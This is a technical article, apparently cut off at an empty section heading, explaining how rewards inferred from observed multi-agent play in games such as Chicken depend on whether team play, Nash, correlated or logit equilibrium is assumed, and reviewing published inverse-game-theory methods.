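# How Rewards Inferred from Multi-Agent Behavior Depend on the Assumed Solution Concept

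## Reward inference in games and the assumption about play

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does. An observer assumes that the agent acts well by its own standards and looks for a reward function (a number for each situation and action) that makes the observed behavior consistent with that assumption. The multi-agent version, also known as inverse game theory, concerns agents whose rewards depend on one another's actions, such as drivers at a crossing, bidders in an auction, or rangers and poachers in a wildlife reserve. Here "acting well" has no single meaning, because the best action for one agent depends on what the others do. The observer has to assume something about how the agents arrive at their actions together, and the inferred rewards depend on that assumption.

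The demonstrations are the agents' recorded joint behavior. An inferrer is an algorithm that takes the demonstrations and an assumption about play, and returns a reward function for each agent.

### Games and solution concepts

In a normal-form game, the agents act simultaneously. Each agent i picks an action aᵢ from a finite set and receives a reward Rᵢ(a) that depends on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each either stays on course or leaves the road. The payoffs are from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with driver 1's reward first in each cell.

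| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stays | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Driver 1 leaves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A Markov game adds states and time. In state s the agents choose a joint action a, each agent receives Rᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and agent i cares about its discounted total,

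Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The value to player i of playing a now and following π afterwards is Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′; π), where the sum is over next states s′. Using Qᵢ in place of Rᵢ as the payoff makes each state a normal-form game, so definitions for normal-form games apply at each state.

A solution concept is a rule that determines which joint behavior counts as the outcome of a game with given rewards. Four of them matter here.

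Centralized control, or team play, supposes one planner who picks everybody's actions to maximize the sum of rewards:

a* ∈ argmaxₐ Σᵢ Rᵢ(a).

The planner has to know every agent's rewards, and the agents have to comply even when one of them could do better by deviating alone. In Chicken, both drivers leave, for a total reward of 12.

In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, and none gains by deviating alone. Write Uᵢ for agent i's expected reward and π₋ᵢ for the strategies of the others. Then for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′,

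Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π).

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent must correctly predict how the others will play. The review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) lists this mutual knowledge, and the unwavering rationality that goes with it, among the concept's practical limits. Both drivers leaving is not a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, because a driver who expects the other to leave does better by staying and getting 7. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver stays, and a mixed one in which each driver stays with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67.

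A correlated equilibrium lets some outside device, a traffic light for instance, draw a joint action from a distribution σ and tell each agent only its own part. No agent gains by disobeying: for every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0, summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

An agent has to know σ and its own rewards, but not the other agents' rewards. A device that picks among the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability gives each driver an expected reward of 5, more than the mixed Nash equilibrium does. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' actions are drawn independently.

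Noisy best response drops the idea that agents always take the best action. In its usual logit form, agent i takes action aᵢ with probability

pᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(λᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ′)), summed over all its actions aᵢ′,

where uᵢ(aᵢ) is the reward it expects from aᵢ and the precision λᵢ sets how reliably it picks better actions. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a strict best response. What the agents must know depends on how they form uᵢ. If they average over one another's mixed strategies, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, and they need to know those strategies. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, use a lighter version in which each agent responds to the last joint action it saw, so that it needs only that observation and its own payoffs. In Chicken with λ = 1, the quantal response equilibrium has each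 driver staying about 43 percent of the time.

### Why the answer is a set

So far, one table of rewards has produced several different behaviors. The inverse problem starts from observed behavior and infers the rewards. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) define an inverse game as a game with the payoffs removed and an observed strategy profile added. A solution is any set of payoffs that makes the profile an equilibrium. Using another solution concept changes only what "equilibrium" means in this definition, so the concept is an input to the problem. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) say that the observer must know the concept beforehand because the agents' actions cannot reveal it. That is a little too strong, since correlated actions, for example, rule out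 independent strategies, but most inference methods do assume the concept is known.

Many rewards fit the same behavior. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so nobody gains by deviating and any behavior is a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium and a team optimum. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a nontrivial example, the stag hunt, in which two hunters each go after a stag or a hare and do well if they choose alike. If an observer sees both hunt stag and assumes Nash play, they can infer only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when the other hunter goes for hare can be anything. The observation therefore fits games in which stag is the best action whatever the other hunter does, as well as games with new equilibria in which the hunters choose differently.

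How much freedom is left, and where, depends on the solution concept:

- Under centralized control the demonstrations constrain only the sum of the rewards, as the condition that Lin and colleagues derive makes plain. Any amount can move from one agent's reward to another's without affecting the fit. Even when the team shares a single reward, *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the fitting set as r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a)·1[π(a | s) = 0] + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with any nonnegative ζ and any function V. Joint actions that the team never takes may be arbitrarily bad.
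- Under Nash play each agent's reward faces its own constraints, but only on what that agent would get by deviating while the others carry on as before. Correlated equilibrium has constraints of the same sort, one set for each recommendation.
- Under logit play inequalities give way to equations. The log of the ratio of two action probabilities equals λ times the difference in expected reward, so the zero reward fits only an agent that chooses uniformly at random. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, point out that even so the observer learns only rewards averaged over the opponent's play, and those only up to a constant shift. If λ is unknown, the scale is open too.

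Suppose an agent takes one action 99 percent of the time and another 1 percent. In an exact Nash equilibrium, an agent mixes only between equally good actions, so the two must have the same expected reward. Under logit play with λ = 1, the rare action's expected reward is lower by ln 99, about 4.6. Exact Nash play also makes rewards hard to infer from samples, because an action can be worse than the others only if its probability is exactly zero, and no fixed number of samples can always distinguish zero from a tiny positive probability. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as a result, the set of rewards that fit the observed play cannot be learned in the worst case.

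More data of the same kind may not help under logit play either. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, an observer that watches one fixed pair of policies cannot guarantee a near-optimal strategy, however long it watches. For games with several steps, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) likewise finds that multiple rewards are consistent with the observed play whenever a rank condition on that play fails.

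### Selection rules and hidden choices

An inferrer that returns one reward therefore needs a selection rule, a further criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. The rule may favor rewards near a prior guess, sparse rewards, or rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The inferrer may also restrict the candidates beforehand to a reward class, usually rewards that are linear in a few known features, Rᵢ(a) = φᵢ(a)·wᵢ, so that it only has to find the weights wᵢ. Most methods return a single reward, but Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit and leave the choice for later.

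Selection rules tend to travel with solution concepts, and this is a nuisance for anyone who wants to compare the concepts. Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior for centralized control: among the rewards that fit, their inferrer takes the one that minimizes

½ Σᵢ (rᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (rᵢ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the prior guess for agent i's reward vector rᵢ and the matrix Σᵢ says how firmly to hold it. For Nash and correlated equilibrium they switch to a linear program. Its objective favors rewards under which the demonstrated play earns a large total and falls little short of the best joint outcome, and it can include a penalty for nonzero entries. (The shortfall alone would not do, since the zero reward minimizes it.) So if their team inferrer and their Nash inferrer disagree about some demonstrations, the solution concept may be the cause, or the prior may be.

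Games with several equilibria add another choice to reward inference. Chicken, for example, has three Nash equilibria and infinitely many correlated equilibria, and neither definition determines which one the agents play. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. An inference method can accept any reward that makes the demonstrated behavior an equilibrium, or only rewards that make it the equilibrium the agents would have selected. Lin and colleagues take the second approach and assume that agents play the equilibrium with the highest total reward. They treat this equilibrium as unique, though in a symmetric game two mirror-image equilibria can tie for the highest total.

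Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming logit play to avoid having to choose among equilibria, on the ground that it leaves only one. It does when play is noisy enough, but in Chicken at λ = 5 there is a quantal response equilibrium close to each of the two outcomes where one driver stays and the other swerves, and another in between. The need to choose an equilibrium therefore returns as play gets more precise.

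### Measures of error

Where the true rewards are known, an experimenter can ask how close the recovered ones come. Parameter error does this for the feature weights, as the mean absolute difference between estimated and true weights or as the root of the mean squared difference. Normalized reward error compares the rewards entry by entry. Lin and colleagues first stretch or shrink the recovered vector r to run from 0 to 1,

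r̃ = (r − min r) / (max r − min r),

then take a root-mean-squared difference from the true reward and average over the two agents.

Other measures look at behavior. The reoptimized policy is the behavior obtained by solving the game again with the recovered rewards. Its regret for agent i, computed with the true rewards, is the most that agent i could gain by deviating alone:

Regᵢ(π) = max Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π), with the maximum over πᵢ′.

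The Nash gap is the largest regret among the agents, and it is zero exactly when the policy is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Value lost is how much less true reward the agents earn under the reoptimized policy than under a reference policy, such as the demonstrated one.

A policy can have zero regret and still lose value. If the two drivers in Chicken had been following the device that earns them 5 each, and the reoptimized policy is the mixed Nash equilibrium, the Nash gap is zero but each driver earns a third of a point less. Bergerault and colleagues similarly object that regret holds the other agents fixed, when in practice they would adapt. They measure value lost in a game where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader plans with the follower's inferred reward, and the loss is how much less the leader earns than it could have when the follower acts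 on its real reward.

Reward error needs the most care, because rewards that look far apart can be equivalent. Doubling a reward or adding 5 to every entry does not change an optimal agent's behavior. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for a single agent, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping (adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state), and shifts of reward among possible next states that preserve its expected value. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which removes shaping and then compares the results by correlation, which ignores scale and shift. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) relies on the same idea. The 0-to-1 normalization removes differences in scale and shift but not shaping, and a single extreme entry can squeeze all the others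 together.

In games, which rewards are equivalent also depends on the solution concept. For example, multiplying driver 1's rewards in Chicken by five leaves every Nash and correlated equilibrium unchanged. But a planner who maximizes the sum of rewards now wants driver 1 to stay and driver 2 to leave, because that totals 37, while both leaving totals 36. Under logit play, driver 1 behaves as if its λ had grown fivefold. So no single distance between rewards can be neutral among the assumptions being compared.

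A numerically small error in an inferred reward can also matter, because it may change which action an agent chooses. Lin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with a simulated soccer game, warn that numerical distance from the true reward is a poor guide to how well agents play with the recovered one. In their own soccer experiments, they score rewards by simulating matches.

### The experimental question

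To isolate the effect of the assumption about play, researchers would infer rewards once under each solution concept, keeping the game (apart from its rewards), the demonstrations, the reward class and the selection rule the same. They would first compare the inferred rewards. They would then solve the game with each set of rewards, always using the solution concept the agents really follow and the same equilibrium selection, and compare the resulting policies by the true rewards.

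One of these inferrers is matched, meaning that it assumes the solution concept that generated the demonstrations, and the others are mismatched. The matched inferrer will also make errors because of limited data and its selection rule, so only the additional error of a mismatched inferrer should be attributed to its assumption. The single-agent inferrer, which treats the other agents as part of a passive environment, is another useful comparison. Noisy best response fits the scheme slightly less neatly because its precision λ has no counterpart in the other concepts, so the experimenter must either fix λ or let the inferrer estimate it.

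## One set of observations, four inferred games

Two drivers meet repeatedly at a narrow crossing. In 45 percent of meetings driver 1 goes and driver 2 waits, in another 45 percent driver 2 goes and driver 1 waits, and in the remaining 10 percent both wait. They never both go. An observer knows these frequencies exactly, assumes that both drivers have the same payoffs, and sets the payoff when both wait to 0. The remaining unknowns are the gain g from going alone, the loss l from waiting while the other driver goes, and the harm c from a crash.

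| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | −c, −c | g, −l |
| Driver 1 waits | −l, g | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken with unspecified payoffs. The observer assumes that g is positive but assumes nothing about l or c. For example, l could be negative if a driver enjoys letting others through. All four inferrers below are given the same game, demonstrations and reward class, and for now none of them uses a selection rule, so any difference between their answers comes from the assumption about play.

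### From frequencies to rewards

**Correlated equilibrium.** Suppose a signal coordinates the drivers. A driver with a signal to go knows that the other is waiting, so obeying only requires g ≥ 0. A driver with a signal to wait is less certain: in 45 percent of all meetings the other driver then goes, and in 10 percent the other waits too. Obeying is at least as good as going if

0.45(−l) + 0.10(0) ≥ 0.45(−c) + 0.10g, that is, c ≥ l + 2g/9.

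This requirement is weak because a driver who gets a signal to wait can infer that the other is going with probability 0.45/0.55, about 82 percent. A crash therefore need only be slightly worse than waiting to keep that driver from going.

**Nash equilibrium.** Now suppose the drivers choose independently, each going 45 percent of the time. They mix between the two actions only if both are equally good:

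0.45(−c) + 0.55g = 0.45(−l), that is, c = l + 11g/9.

The inequality is now an equation, and the gap c − l is five and a half times the smallest gap that correlated equilibrium allows. The chance that a driver who goes will meet the other driver is now only 45 percent, so a crash has to be worse to cancel out the gain from going.

This calculation uses each driver's frequencies separately. Independent drivers with these frequencies would crash in about 20 percent of meetings, but the demonstrations contain no crashes, so a test for correlation would show, given enough meetings, that the drivers are not acting independently. An inferrer that never looks at the joint frequencies would miss this. A single-agent inferrer arrives at the same equation because it treats the other driver as a hazard present 45 percent of the time. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) base a method on this agreement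 in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They infer each player's reward separately while holding the others to their demonstrated behavior, and prove that, with a suitable single-agent algorithm, a demonstrated Nash equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards.

**Noisy best response.** In a quantal response equilibrium, the logit equation for going rather than waiting is

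ln(0.45/0.55) = λ[0.55g − 0.45(c − l)], that is, c − l = (0.55g + 0.2007/λ)/0.45.

With g = λ = 1, the gap is about 1.67, compared with the Nash value of 1.22. It is larger because the drivers go slightly less than half the time, which under logit play implies that going is slightly worse than waiting. The gap is 2.11 at λ = 0.5 and falls toward the Nash value as λ grows.

The observer cannot determine λ from the frequencies. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show that in zero-sum games, a precise player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. They estimate rewards and precision together by fixing the overall size of the reward in advance, which works if the observed play gives enough independent equations. Here the two drivers have identical frequencies, so even after setting g = 1, the observer has only one equation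 for two unknowns, c − l and λ.

The inferred game also depends on what the drivers respond to. Suppose each driver responds to what the other did at their last meeting, as in the model of Aguirre Salazar and colleagues. With g = λ = 1, a driver goes 73 percent of the time after the other has waited. For the long-run frequency to be 45 percent, the driver must go only about 11 percent of the time after the other has gone, which requires a gap of 2.13. So two standard forms of noisy best response, with the same λ and data, give answers that differ by more than the quantal response and Nash answers do.

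**Centralized control.** An exact planner mixes among three outcomes only if they give the same total reward. The total is g − l when one driver goes and 0 when both wait, so l = g. A crash gives −2c, which must not exceed 0, so c ≥ 0.

Correlated equilibrium, Nash play and logit play all constrain the gap c − l but not l itself, because adding a constant to a driver's payoff whenever the *other* driver goes does not affect what the driver should do. By contrast, assuming a central planner fixes l but allows any nonnegative crash cost, including zero.

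The exact tie depends on how the planner is assumed to choose. If the planner instead chose joint actions by a logit rule with precision λ, the frequencies would give g − l = ln(4.5)/λ, about 1.50/λ, and the absence of crashes would make c infinite.

### Adding a rule for equilibrium selection

The correlated reading changes considerably if the observer also assumes, as Lin and colleagues do, that agents play the equilibrium with the highest total reward. In every game that fits the demonstrations under this reading, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. In two-action games of this kind, the set of correlated equilibria has five corners, a result Aguirre Salazar and colleagues take from earlier work. The corners here are the two outcomes in which the same driver always goes and the other waits, the mixed Nash equilibrium, and two partly coordinated patterns, one in which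 the drivers never crash and one in which they never both wait. The highest total reward always occurs at a corner, though several corners may tie.

If g > l, the total is highest when exactly one driver goes at each meeting. In the demonstrations, nobody moves in 10 percent of meetings, so they fall short of the best equilibrium and no reward with g > l fits. If l > g, the best equilibrium is the crash-free corner, where both drivers wait as often as their incentives permit. The demonstrations lie at that corner only if c = l + 2g/9. If l = g, all crash-free equilibria have the same total, and the original inequality still applies.

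So with the same solution concept and data, a rule for choosing among equilibria excludes every game with g > l. For every game with l > g, it replaces an inequality with an equation.

### Solving the inferred games again

Set g = 1, and let the drivers play each inferred game without a signal, in its symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium. If each goes with probability p, going and waiting are equally good when

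−pc + (1 − p) = −pl, that is, p = 1/(1 + c − l).

Both go, and crash, in a fraction p² of meetings.

| Assumption used to infer the rewards | Inferred rewards | Each driver goes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium, smallest gap | c − l = 0.22 | 82% | 67% |
| Nash equilibrium | c − l = 1.22 | 45% | 20% |
| Logit response, λ = 1 | c − l = 1.67 | 37% | 14% |
| Centralized control, c = 2 | l = 1, c = 2 | 50% | 25% |

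The Nash-inferred game necessarily reproduces how often each driver goes or waits, but not the correlation between their actions. In this game, both drivers wait in 30 percent of meetings, and one gets through while the other waits in about half, compared with 90 percent in the demonstrations.

The 82 percent at the boundary of the correlated reading matches the earlier figure because both come from the same indifference condition. At the smallest allowed gap, a driver signaled to wait is indifferent between waiting and going while believing that the other goes with probability 9/11. In the mixed equilibrium, the other driver's behavior must produce that same indifference, so each driver must go with probability 9/11. Larger gaps fit the data equally well and predict fewer crashes. With a gap of 9, crashes would occur in only 1 percent of meetings. The correlated reading alone therefore allows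 any positive crash rate up to 67 percent, and a selection rule is needed to choose one.

The 14 percent figure for the logit-inferred game applies if the drivers stop making errors. If they play it with the same noise, λ = 1, they go 45 percent of the time again and crash in 20 percent of meetings.

When rewards are inferred by assuming centralized control, the crash rate they predict for drivers who act on their own depends on c, which the data barely constrain. If c is below 1, crashing is less bad for a driver than waiting, so both drivers always go and crash every time they meet. If c is above 1, the crash rate is 1/c². These rewards can therefore lead to frequent crashes among independent drivers, even though they fit the demonstrations perfectly when a planner controls both drivers.

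A planner who took over one of the other inferred games would face the opposite gap in knowledge. If l is not negative, the planner never causes a crash, whichever of the three readings supplied the rewards. But the planner sends one driver through if l < 1 and keeps both waiting if l > 1, and the readings do not determine l. For instance, l = 0 with c = 1.22 and l = 2 with c = 3.22 both satisfy the Nash equation. Independent drivers would play these two games the same way, but the planner would send a driver through at every meeting in the first and never in the second.

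The inferred rewards account for less of the crash rate than the table suggests. The games inferred under correlated, Nash and logit play all have two pure Nash equilibria without crashes. Every gap is at least 2/9, so the demonstrated pattern is a correlated equilibrium of all three games, and drivers who kept their signal could go on as before. The crashes arise because the signal disappears and the drivers settle on the mixed equilibrium. The inferred gap then determines how many crashes there are. Barbara and colleagues warn more generally that, without further restrictions such as a unique equilibrium, new equilibria computed from recovered payoffs may perform arbitrarily badly in the original game.

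### The origin of inverse correlated equilibrium

The calculation for correlated play goes back to Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2010), in *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*. They wanted to predict agents' behavior without knowing the agents' rewards, and also used Chicken at an intersection as their test case. Each driver got 1 for going alone, −10 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In the demonstrations, one player drove straight 60 percent of the time and the other the remaining 40 percent, with no crashes. The inferrer then chose the most random (maximum-entropy) joint behavior that satisfied its rationality conditions, and under that behavior the cars crashed in about 4 percent of meetings.

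Waugh and his coauthors call this outcome a correlated equilibrium too, but by their printed numbers it is only approximately one. Going straight gives a driver 0.333 × 1 − 0.037 × 10, or about −0.04 per meeting, while stopping instead would give 0. The more interesting point is that a method trained on crash-free driving predicts crashes at all.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, developed the approach further. They measure regret as the most that any player could gain, on average, by a rule such as "when the signal is to wait, go". Since the observer does not know the true weights w, they require the predicted behavior σ̂ to have no more regret than the demonstrated behavior σ̃ under *every* possible w:

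R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ̃, w) for all w.

They call this condition strong rationality and prove that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints on σ̂, even though it covers infinitely many weight vectors. Their method again chooses the maximum-entropy behavior that satisfies these constraints. The optimization yields reward weights as a by-product.

The two-driver example shows how strict the condition can be. Let g, l and c be free weights. If only crashes matter, the demonstrated pattern has no regret but any prediction that includes crashes does, so the prediction cannot include any. If c − l is exactly 2g/9, the demonstrated pattern still has no regret, and this limits how often both drivers may wait relative to how often one goes. If going alone is bad and nothing else matters, neither driver may go alone more often than in the demonstrations. Together these comparisons leave only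 the original 45, 45 and 10 percent.

The method avoids the crashes in the table because it never selects a single reward, but it merely repeats the data. In the 2010 experiment, the prediction could differ more from the data because the only feature was the true reward, which gave the inferrer far fewer weight vectors to compare. Whether the prediction contains crashes therefore depends on the reward class as well as the solution concept.

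The approach is more useful with more players. In the main experiment of Waugh and colleagues, seven simulated drivers each chose among four routes home, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers followed an approximate correlated equilibrium with high total reward, and their rewards depended mostly on travel time and slightly on fuel. The method came close to its best predictive accuracy after 16 observations. With limited data, it predicted better than the alternatives, including a single-agent method trained separately on each driver. After about 10,000 observations, however, simply counting outcomes predicted better.

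The researchers then changed the game, for example by adding a highway, and compared the method with a logistic model of the joint outcome. They scored both by log-loss, which penalizes assigning low probability to what happens. With the new highway, the method's log-loss was 3.09 and the logistic model's was 4.18, while the true distribution's would be about 2.7. The method also had a lower log-loss than the logistic model in three other altered games.

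The experiment is limited evidence about solution concepts. The inferrer assumed the same solution concept that produced the behavior, and the single-agent inferrer used for comparison differed in more than its assumption about play. The scores also measure predictions, not how close the recovered weights came to the true ones.

Bestick, Ratliff and colleagues (2013), in *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings*, infer the rewards themselves. For each agent, they use a linear program to compute the set of reward parameters under which the observed play is a correlated equilibrium. Applied to the two drivers, this method gives c ≥ l + 2g/9 and g ≥ 0. They tested it on a simulated game of Chicken, and then on a real trial of a mobile fitness game in which five players weighed their privacy against rewards for burning calories.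 Nobody knew the true weights of the players in the fitness game, so that trial could not show whether the inferred weights were correct.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues object that the linear program imposes the equilibrium conditions directly on the observed frequencies, without modeling the distribution that produced them. The objection has some merit for small samples. In a sample of 20 meetings, both drivers wait in 10 percent, or two meetings. If by chance both waited in four meetings and each driver went alone in eight, the bound would rise from c ≥ l + 2g/9 to c ≥ l + g/2.

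An observer who controls the signal agents receive can learn more than one who only watches. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator who recommends actions and sees whether the agents comply. If the agents follow a quantal response rule, the moderator can learn the game up to scale and shift.

### Demonstrations with only one outcome

Now suppose that driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always waits. For this to be a Nash equilibrium, driver 1 must not prefer waiting, so g ≥ 0, and driver 2 must not prefer a crash, so c ≥ l. Correlated equilibrium gives the same inequalities, because a driver learns nothing new about the other from a signal that never changes.

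In general, let all the probability fall on a single joint action a*. The correlated-equilibrium condition for agent i is a sum over the others' actions, and only one term survives:

Rᵢ(a*) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a*₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every alternative aᵢ′.

When the agents always play the same action pair, the correlated-equilibrium condition reduces to the Nash condition, because recommendations that the signal never gives add no constraints. Two inference methods with the same reward class and selection rule, one assuming Nash play and the other correlated play, must therefore return the same reward from a single repeated action pair. Any difference must come from something other than the solution concept. The two conditions also agree whenever the agents' actions are statistically independent, even if they are random. Centralized control instead requires g ≥ l and g − l ≥ −2c, so driver 1's gain must at least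 make up for driver 2's loss.

Logit play cannot produce such demonstrations at all with finite rewards and finite λ. Driver 1 faces an opponent who always waits, so if driver 1 goes with probability q,

λg = ln(q/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is 4.6 at q = 0.99 and 6.9 at q = 0.999, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. For driver 2, λ(c − l) also grows without limit. An observer cannot tell whether the stakes are very large or the drivers are very precise. Virk and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every action when they guarantee the accuracy of their estimates.

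A single exception can make the inferred values of g differ widely between solution concepts. If driver 1 waits once in 1,000 meetings while driver 2 still always waits, exact Nash play and correlated equilibrium both imply g = 0, while logit play with λ = 1 gives g = 6.9. If there are no exceptions, the logit estimate is infinite, which an inferrer might avoid in practice by adding half an observation to each count. The estimate of λg after N meetings is then ln(2N + 1), which rises from 5.3 after 100 meetings to 9.9 after 10,000, even though the driver does the same thing every time.

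## Team play, Nash and correlated equilibrium in simulated grid games

The crossing has two actions and one state, so an observer can work out by hand what each assumption implies, but doing this for games with many states takes a computer. Lin and colleagues built a reward-inference method for each of five solution concepts and tested the methods on simulated agents that walk home across a small grid or play a simple form of soccer. Their main table, which is easy to misread, compares team play, Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium.

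### Earlier inferrers with a single assumption

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) assumed a central controller that maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. The agents were traffic signals at four simulated intersections. Each signal observed whether traffic was low, medium or high for each of its four settings, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states, and chose which setting got the green light. A joint model would have needed about 40 million states, so despite assuming central control, the researchers weighted the signals equally and solved a separate problem for each one. The demonstrations came from hand-written rules for each signal, not from a planner.

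The learned policy agreed with the rules in more states as the number of examples grew, but beyond about 8,000 examples it began to depart from them. Natarajan and colleagues attributed this to the learner improving on the rules. The experiment could not measure reward error because nobody had specified a true reward, but it did show that the selection rule affected the inferred rewards. Penalizing the sum of the absolute rewards left most states with a reward of zero, while penalizing the squares gave most states a nonzero reward and smaller differences between them.

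*Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems* (Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues, 2012) also inferred each agent's reward separately. Its method, d-MIRL, assumes Nash play. Among the rewards that make the demonstrations an equilibrium, it looks for one under which the demonstrated play beats the agent's best alternative by a wide margin, and it penalizes nonzero entries. Lin and colleagues extended d-MIRL to rewards that depend on actions as well as states, and used it as a baseline.

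### Five solution concepts as linear constraints

Lin and colleagues assume that the observer knows the demonstrated policy π and the transition probabilities exactly. The Q-values of each agent are then linear in its reward:

Qᵢ = Dπ rᵢ, with Dπ = I + γP(I − γGπ)⁻¹Bπ.

Here Bπ averages over the joint actions that π prescribes, Gπ holds the state transition probabilities under π, and P holds them for each joint action. Any linear condition on the Q-values is therefore a linear condition on the rewards, which standard optimization software can handle. In the table, Qᵢ(π) is agent i's value when both agents follow π, and each condition must hold in every state.

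| Solution concept | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|
| Team play | Q₁(π) + Q₂(π) ≥ Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) for every joint action a |
| Nash equilibrium | Qᵢ(π) ≥ Qᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every action aᵢ of agent i |
| Correlated equilibrium | No gain from replacing any recommended action with another |
| Coordination equilibrium | Qᵢ(π) ≥ Qᵢ(a) for each agent and every joint action a |
| Adversarial equilibrium | The Nash condition, and Qᵢ(π) ≤ Qᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every action a₋ᵢ of the opponent |

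Coordination and adversarial equilibrium are special kinds of Nash equilibrium, and a game may have neither. In a coordination equilibrium, each agent gets the highest payoff possible under any joint action. In an adversarial equilibrium, no agent is worse off if its opponent changes strategy. Lin and colleagues give the example of two power suppliers competing in a local market.

In the stag hunt, these two assumptions lead to opposite bounds on a hunter's reward. Suppose both hunters always go for the stag. An observer who assumes a coordination equilibrium infers that a hunter who goes for the stag alone earns *at most* what he earns when both do, while an observer who assumes an adversarial equilibrium infers that he earns *at least* that much. In the version that Lin and colleagues describe, each hunter earns 2 when both go for the stag and a lone stag hunter earns 0, so the observer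 who assumes an adversarial equilibrium would be wrong.

Lin and colleagues specify which solution concept each inferrer uses because they hold that the agents' actions cannot reveal it. Supplying the concept is still common. *DIML* (2026), which introduces a method for learning the payoff rules that a group of agents faces, describes multi-agent reward inference as working under specific solution concepts. But *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a linear program that tests whether behavior is consistent with one form of cooperation, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. The test applies when the agents optimize under shared linear constraints.

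### Two ways of picking a reward

For team play, coordination and adversarial equilibrium, Lin and colleagues treat the equilibrium as unique. The demonstrated policy therefore has probability 1 under rewards that satisfy the constraints and 0 under all others. They use the Gaussian prior to choose among the rewards that satisfy the constraints.

The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on the prior guess, which the inferrer changes only where it conflicts with the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every constraint in the table, so if that were the prior guess, the inferrer would return it whatever the agents did.

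For Nash and correlated equilibrium, Lin and colleagues know of no linear condition that makes the demonstrations the equilibrium with the highest total reward. They require only that the demonstrations be an equilibrium, and leave the rest to their linear program:

maximize Σₛ [V(s) − κ(y(s) − V(s))] − β(‖r₁‖₁ + ‖r₂‖₁).

V(s) is the agents' total value from state s under the demonstrated policy. y(s) is an upper bound on the total they could get by taking any joint action once and then returning to that policy. The constants κ and β weight the shortfall and the penalty on nonzero rewards.

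Lin and colleagues support this objective with a theorem about which equilibrium of a given game comes closest to team play. But the program holds the observed policy fixed and compares possible games, so the theorem does not guarantee that the demonstrations are the best equilibrium of the inferred game.

The objective also makes the concepts harder to distinguish, because it steers the Nash and correlated inferrers toward rewards under which the agents also act as a team. When the shortfall is zero, no joint action would raise the total, so the demonstrations satisfy the team-play condition as well. Every term in the program doubles when the rewards double, so the optimum is either zero or unbounded unless something else fixes the scale. Lin and colleagues allow further terms based on knowledge of the particular game.

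### Two agents walking home

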